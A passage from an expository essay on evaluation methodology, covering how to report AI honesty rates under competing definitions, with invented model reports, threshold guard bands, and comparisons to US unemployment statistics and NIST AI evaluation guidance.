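The teams can look for the cause by exchanging 500 answers and comparing their labels. If the labels match, the difference probably comes from the prompts or the model's settings. If the labels differ, the teams should discuss the answers on which they disagree. They might discover that the third team doesn't count a misleading omission if the user could have cleared it up with one more question. The written definition doesn't cover this case, so the teams were using two definitions. If both are admissible, the teams can report about 82% for one and 88% for the other.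 If the third team's software had instead cut off the ends of long answers, the teams should correct that error rather than report a second definition.

When the teams don't yet know why their results disagree, *Titanic overconfidence* advises against enlarging their uncertainties just enough to make the results appear to agree, because a consistency test can pass while the uncertainties are still far too small. In the printed line example, adding a quarter of the missing variance to each result was enough for the test to find no inconsistency.

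Averaging is also premature. The mean of several methods is better than any one result if each method has its own independent errors, because those errors tend to cancel. But if the teams' methods measure different things, their mean of 84% would be the honesty rate under neither definition, and a fourth team that repeated the work carefully would get either 82% or 88%, depending on the definition it used.

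## Reporting the result, comparing systems and applying a threshold

For model A's honesty, the evaluator has three rates (0.62, 0.74 and 0.81), a standard uncertainty for each, and a range. Most readers will see only a sentence or two about these results, and some will use that to choose a product or check whether the model meets a requirement. So the report should make it hard to quote a figure without the definition of honesty used to calculate it.

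### A model report

This invented report is for the ministry that wants an honest assistant for the general public. The ± values are expanded uncertainties with a coverage factor of 2.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model A, version of 1 October 2026, with the developer's standard instructions and default reasoning time |
| Purpose | To help the ministry decide whether to offer A to the public; target uncertainty 0.02 |
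| Test | 10,000 prompts, drawn at random from ordinary use in September 2026; two trained raters labelled every answer |
| Lenient definition | The answer asserts nothing the model itself rejects as false: 0.81 ± 0.008 |
| Middle definition | It also doesn't mislead with true statements: 0.74 ± 0.009 |
| Strict definition | It also doesn't withhold a fact the user clearly needed: 0.62 ± 0.010 |
| Range across definitions | 0.62–0.81; allowing for sampling error, 0.610–0.818 contains all three rates with a probability of at least 95% |
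| Excluded definitions | "Statements match the world", because it measures accuracy, which has its own report; "every claim has a cited source", because no panel member defended it for this purpose |
| Not covered | Users who put pressure on the model, languages other than English, later versions, and labelling mistakes, which could move each rate by up to 0.01 |
| Panel | Names and votes of the nine members, who published the definitions on 15 August 2026, before the test |

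A one-sentence summary might read, "Model A was honest in 62% to 81% of its answers, depending on whether misleading with true statements and withholding needed facts count as dishonest." The sentence is long, but a journalist who copies it will also copy the reason for the range.

The range across definitions is 0.19, more than nine times the target uncertainty, although the uncertainty within each definition is well below the target. The evaluator should tell the ministry this. More testing won't narrow the range, so the ministry has to choose a definition or make a decision that doesn't depend on which definition is used.

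The line about what the figures don't cover can only list problems that somebody has thought of. Bokulich and Parker, in *Understanding Data Uncertainty*, describe how physicists on the OPERA experiment reported in 2011 that neutrinos had arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. Their uncertainty budget covered every source they knew of, and its two main components were only about 7 nanoseconds each. The early arrival turned out to be an error caused by a fibre-optic cable that wasn't fully screwed in and a drifting clock. An AI evaluator could overlook a software fault that cuts off the ends of long answers and makes every rate in the report wrong by more than its stated uncertainty.

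### A precedent in unemployment statistics

The US government has long published several definitions of one contested property side by side. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) gives these six seasonally adjusted measures of "labor underutilization" for October 2026.

| Measure | Who counts | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| U-1 | People unemployed for 15 weeks or longer | 1.9% |
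| U-2 | People who lost a job or completed a temporary one | 1.9% |
| U-3 | Everyone without a job who is available for work and has looked for it in the past four weeks, or is waiting for recall from a layoff | 4.1% |
| U-4 | U-3 plus discouraged workers, who have stopped looking for reasons to do with the job market | 4.4% |
| U-5 | U-4 plus others who want a job and looked in the past year, but not in the past four weeks | 5.1% |
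| U-6 | U-5 plus people who work part time because they can't get full-time work | 7.9% |

U-3 is the official unemployment rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says this concept has been under review since the household survey began in 1940, and that the other measures are for people who want a narrower or broader definition. The bureau reports the six measures separately instead of combining them into a range. A range of 1.9% to 7.9% would be less useful, because an official worried about long-term joblessness needs U-1 and one worried about short working hours needs U-6.

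The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2014) notes that its six measures of labor underutilization generally follow similar trends but sometimes diverge. Between September and October 2026, U-3, the headline unemployment rate, fell by 0.1 points while U-6 rose by 0.3, mainly because 339,000 more people were working part time involuntarily. The fall in U-3 means little by itself, since the 90% interval for a monthly change is about ±0.3 points when unemployment is near 6%. U-3 was 4.3% in both May 2025 and May 2026, while U-1 rose from 1.5% to 1.8% and U-6 from 7.8% to 8.1% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Table A-15. Alternative measures of labor underutilization*, 2026). The Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank, cited such measures to argue that the unchanged headline rate for May hid weakness in the labor market. It could use official data to argue this because the bureau publishes all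 six measures together.

Readers also need the definition of U-3 to interpret the latest headline figure. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) reports that U-3 dipped to 4% in November even though employers cut 6,000 jobs and 178,000 people left the workforce. U-3 doesn't count people who have given up looking for work as unemployed.

Some definitions of unemployment are not among the six official ones. The Ludwig Institute for Shared Economic Prosperity, a private organization, publishes a "True Rate of Unemployment" that also counts people who earn poverty wages. This rate was 24.8% for November 2025, according to Georgia CEO's *Nearly One-in-Four Workers 'Functionally Unemployed,' Says Ludwig Institute* (2026). FRED's *Total Unemployed, Plus All Persons Marginally Attached to the Labor Force* (2026) gives U-6 for the same month as 8.4%, without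 seasonal adjustment. One can reasonably object that a badly paid full-time worker is poor rather than unemployed, but the example shows that a definition outside the official list can give a rate above the official range.

### One number or several

For many uses, one conventional definition is better than a range. A contract needs a single rule, and a developer comparing the honesty of this year's model with last year's can use any admissible definition that stays the same. The convention should be stable and well documented, and its users should know what it omits. No definition of honesty in AI models yet has decades of comparable data behind it, as U-3, the official US unemployment rate, does. For now, an evaluator can follow the example of the Bureau of Labor Statistics by choosing one definition for the headline result, announcing it before the test, and printing the results for the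 other definitions directly underneath.

A composite score is better when somebody has to act on a total and can defend the weights. For example, an insurer that pays for every kind of harm a chatbot causes could weight each kind by its average cost. Otherwise, a composite mostly hides information. With equal weights, model A's three rates average 0.723, and so would those of a hypothetical model C that scores 0.72, 0.72 and 0.73 under the strict, middle and lenient definitions. But 27% of C's answers assert something the model rejects as false, compared with 19% of A's. The rest of A's dishonesty under the strict definition is misleading with true statements or withholding facts, which C hardly ever does. The two models need different remedies, but a buyer who sees only the average can't tell them apart.

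Composite scores also need their own uncertainty. NIST developed an index called CoRIx for ARIA 0.1, a pilot evaluation of AI systems, and its planned work includes weighting the indicators and propagating measurement uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) instead reports twelve separate metrics of AI agent reliability for 14 models. Twelve numbers are harder to read than one, but a buyer can ignore the ones that don't matter for the intended use.

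### Comparing systems definition by definition

Suppose the evaluator gives model B the same 10,000 prompts, and it scores 0.58, 0.70 and 0.78 under the three definitions. Its range of 0.58–0.78 overlaps most of A's range of 0.62–0.81. The ranges are wide because the definitions differ, and changing the definition moves both models' scores in the same direction. The comparison should therefore hold the definition fixed, because readers used to error bars may take the overlap to mean that the test can't separate the models.

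| Definition | Model A | Model B | Difference | Standard uncertainty of the difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.0069 | 5.8 |
| Middle | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.0063 | 6.3 |
| Lenient | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.0057 | 5.3 |

Model A leads under every definition by more than five standard uncertainties, so the evaluator can call it the more honest model without choosing a definition.

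The table treats the two models' results as independent, which is cautious because both received the same prompts. Suppose that under the strict definition, only A is honest on 12% of the prompts and only B on 8%. The standard uncertainty of the difference is then

u = √((0.12 + 0.08 − 0.04²)/10,000) = 0.0045,

and A's lead is nine times as large. To make this calculation possible, the evaluator should publish the labels for each prompt as well as the rates.

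The claim that A leads under *every* definition needs no correction for making three comparisons, because it holds only if all three leads are real, and each lead has to pass its own test. A claim that A leads under *at least one* definition does need a correction. If two models were equally honest and an evaluator compared them under 20 unrelated definitions, testing each at the 5% level, chance alone would produce at least one significant lead for A about 64% of the time.

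B's developer might still advertise that B scores 0.78 and A only 0.62. Both figures are correct, but B's is based on the lenient definition and A's on the strict one.

### When the ranking depends on the definition

Some comparisons have no clear winner. Suppose models X and Y each receive 100 factual questions and may decline to answer instead of guessing.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
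| Right | 70 | 30 |
| Wrong | 18 | 21 |
| Declined | 12 | 49 |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 60% | 30% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 18% | 21% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions attempted | 20% | 41% |

X gives slightly fewer wrong answers in total than Y, and an answer from X is more likely to be right. X looks twice as bad when we count only the questions each system fails to answer correctly, because X usually gives a wrong answer to those questions, while Y usually declines to answer.

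With 100 questions, the difference between 18% and 21% is about half its standard uncertainty, so the evaluator can't tell which model gives fewer wrong answers overall. If the shares stayed the same with 10,000 questions, the difference would be more than five times its standard uncertainty, and the evaluator could treat the reversal as real.

The independent firm Artificial Analysis tests models' factual knowledge with AA-Omniscience. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly. X has a rate of 60% and Y a rate of 30%.

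Only 18 of X's 88 answers were wrong, but a reader could easily take 60% to mean that most of them were. The number of false answers also depends on how often the model is right. On 100 questions, a model with a rate of 60% that got 90 right would give six false answers, while a model with a rate of 15% that got 40 right would give nine.

The measure can also get worse when a model improves. If Y learned the right answers to 30 of the questions it had declined, its hallucination rate would rise from 21/70, or 30%, to 21/40, or 52.5%, although it gave no additional false answers. The rate is still suitable for testing whether a model admits ignorance, which is one definition of honesty. For other purposes, the evaluator should report the number of right, wrong and declined answers so that readers can calculate the share they need.

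If the ranking differs between admissible definitions and the purpose of the evaluation doesn't favour one of them, the evaluator shouldn't declare an overall winner. It is enough to report, for example, that system X gives fewer wrong answers and system Y is more likely to admit that it doesn't know.

### Thresholds and guard bands

A regulator or buyer often needs a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a system meets a minimum honesty rate of 0.60. JCGM's 2012 guide *The role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment* (JCGM 106) covers such decisions when the measured value is uncertain. Passing a product that doesn't meet the requirement is a risk for the consumer, and failing one that does is a risk for the producer.

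To reduce one of these risks, the evaluator moves the limit for the measured value away from the requirement by a margin called a guard band. In one of JCGM's examples, police measure speed with a radar that has a relative standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has exceeded a limit of 100 km/h, they should issue a ticket only if the measured speed is at least about 107 km/h.

For honesty, a common choice is a guard band as wide as the expanded uncertainty U = 2u. With a measured rate y and a requirement T, the model

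- passes if y ≥ T + U,
- fails if y ≤ T − U,
- is too close to call in between.

With 10,000 prompts, U is about 0.01 for each rate, so a model needs a measured rate of at least 0.61 to pass a requirement of 0.60. A model whose true rate is just below 0.60 has at most about a 2.3% chance of passing. However, a model with a true rate of 0.605, which meets the requirement, would fail about five times in six. With only 200 prompts, U would be about 0.07, and model A's strict rate of 0.62 would be too close to 0.60 to show whether it meets the requirement.

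Applied to both models, the rule gives these verdicts:

| Requirement | Model | Strict | Middle | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | A | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 0.60 | B | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 0.70 | A | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 0.70 | B | Fail | Too close to call | Pass |

At a threshold of 0.60, the evaluator can pass model A without choosing a definition. At 0.70, A passes under two definitions and fails under the third. More prompts would probably settle B's middle verdict, but they won't change A's mixed result, because each of A's three verdicts is already clear.

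A wider guard band doesn't solve this problem. If the evaluator used the combined result of 0.715 with a standard uncertainty of 0.055, JCGM's method for a normal distribution would give a probability of about 61% that A meets the requirement of 0.70. A clearly meets the requirement if withholding facts is allowed and clearly doesn't if it isn't, but the 61% would make it seem that closer inspection could settle the matter.

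The authority that sets the requirement should therefore decide in advance what happens when the verdicts differ between definitions. If a wrongly approved model could do serious harm, the authority can require a pass under every admissible definition. This protects users, but it lets anyone who can add an extreme definition to the list block every model. Requiring a pass under only one definition lets a developer succeed by getting a single favourable definition admitted. That rule may be acceptable for a first screening, where it removes only the models that fail under every definition.

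The result of a majority vote between definitions depends on how finely the panel has divided them. At a threshold of 0.70, Model A passes under two definitions and fails under the strict one. If the panel split the strict definition into two similar versions, the vote would be tied, even though the model's behaviour hadn't changed.

It is often better to go back to the requirement. "At least 0.70 honest" is incomplete without a definition of honesty, and whoever chose 0.70 probably had one in mind. If the figure came from a survey in which people said they would accept three lies in ten answers, it applies to the lenient definition. Whoever sets the requirement could also set a separate limit for each definition, such as 0.80 for the lenient one and 0.60 for the strict one. Model A's strict rate would then pass, and its lenient rate of 0.81 would be at the edge of its guard band. If nobody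 with the authority to decide has done so, the evaluator should report "pass under two definitions, fail under the strict one" and leave the decision to those who have that authority.

### Safe ranges and informative ones

An evaluator who worries about being wrong can always widen the range by including more definitions. Bokulich and Parker discuss a similar dispute among physicists over how to state the values of fundamental constants when measurements disagree. At a conference in 1970, Peter Bender argued for the safety of keeping conflicting data and accepting a larger uncertainty. He worried that physicists who threw out data would regularly understate their uncertainty. In 1965, Richard Cohen and Jesse DuMond had called such safety "illusory" because a large uncertainty can hide a discrepancy that would have led to a discovery. Barry Taylor added that a precise value prompts others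 to try to disprove it. He admitted that physicists had thrown out the wrong data for one constant in 1965, but he thought the precise wrong value had been more useful than a vague average.

Bokulich and Parker conclude that there is "no one right approach". They think people should judge an uncertainty estimate by whether it is adequate for its purpose. In their example, researchers with a rain gauge want to know whether more than nine inches of rain fell in a month. Wind is by far their largest source of uncertainty. If the wind's effect is much too small to change the answer, a complete uncertainty budget would only waste time.

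An evaluator can use the same test to decide when to stop refining a range. Suppose the requirement for model A is 0.50. With labels from a judge model that is 95% accurate, the strict rate would still be at least about 0.60 before allowing for sampling error, so a more accurate judge wouldn't change the verdict. If the requirement were 0.61, the evaluator would need much better labels.

Taylor's argument for narrow values is weaker for definitions than for physical constants. A better experiment can expose a precise but wrong value for a constant. But if an evaluator reports only 0.81 and omits the strict definition, another laboratory that repeats the work will get 0.81 again. A public argument about the definition might expose the omission, and such an argument is more likely if the report lists the definitions the panel rejected.

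If the panel admitted every definition anyone proposed, the evaluator would almost never be wrong, but the range might run from 0.10 to 0.98, which no buyer could use. Wide ranges make most sense when someone has to avoid a serious harm and so needs to know how bad things could plausibly be. A hospital choosing a chatbot should look at the highest harm rate under any admissible definition, while a researcher who wants to know whether a training method reduces lying learns more from one narrow definition.

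An AI evaluator can serve readers with different needs by publishing the labels under each definition in separate columns. A newspaper can then quote the range, and a ministry can apply its own definition to the same answers. Bokulich and Parker describe a similar practice at NASA, where researchers publish uncertainty estimates for GISTEMP, a record of global temperatures since 1880, as 200 plausible alternative versions of the dataset. They supply a second set of 200 for analyses of large regions. Users can repeat a calculation with each version and see how much the result varies.

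### Current practice

Official guidance now covers part of this. NIST's *New Report* introduces AI 800-3, a February 2026 publication on the statistics of AI evaluations. It points out that evaluators often report a single accuracy without specifying which kind they mean. "Benchmark accuracy" is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test. "Generalized accuracy" is its performance on the larger population of similar questions. Because these are different measurands, they need different intervals.

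In an invented example, a model answers each of 200 questions five times. Suppose the variance between questions is 0.186 and the average variance between answers to the same question is 0.05. The standard uncertainty of its benchmark accuracy comes only from its inconsistency,

u = √(0.05/(5 × 200)) = 0.007.

For generalized accuracy, the choice of questions matters as well, so

u = √((0.186 + 0.05/5)/200) = 0.031.

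Suppose a second model scores four points higher than the first, is equally variable, and has results on each question that are unrelated to the first model's. The difference is four times its standard uncertainty for benchmark accuracy, but smaller than its standard uncertainty for generalized accuracy. When NIST analysed 22 models on three benchmarks, it found pairs that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

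NIST also shows how to use generalized linear mixed models, a kind of regression that can estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each language model. These regressions often give narrower intervals but require more assumptions. They can also separate a language model's inconsistency on a single question from differences between questions. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, but their results on individual questions were more consistent in one set. The same distinction would be useful for honesty, because users can learn to avoid topics on which a model always misleads them, but they can't learn to avoid occasional lies on every topic.

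Researchers have started to apply such methods to safety. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) fits mixed models that account for repeated observations of the same prompt and reports effects with 95% intervals. It also fits separate models for two safety benchmarks, BBQ and SafetyBench, but treats these results as exploratory.

The statistics in AI 800-3 start from answers that somebody has already scored. Scoring is usually straightforward for a multiple-choice physics question. To score honesty, however, the evaluator first has to choose a definition, and an interval for generalized accuracy under one definition doesn't cover the others. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency's draft AI 800-2 on benchmark practices starts with defining the objectives of an evaluation and ends with analysing and reporting the results.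 The list of admissible definitions belongs in the first part, and the rate under each definition belongs in the last.

Developers sometimes report results under more than one definition in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. In its August 2025 card for GPT-5, OpenAI compared the model's reasoning version with its predecessor, o3, on factual errors. For the new model, the share of individual claims that contained an error was 65% lower, and the share of answers with at least one major error was 78% lower. Both measures favour the new model, but quoting the second as "78% fewer errors" omits that it counts answers with at least one major error.
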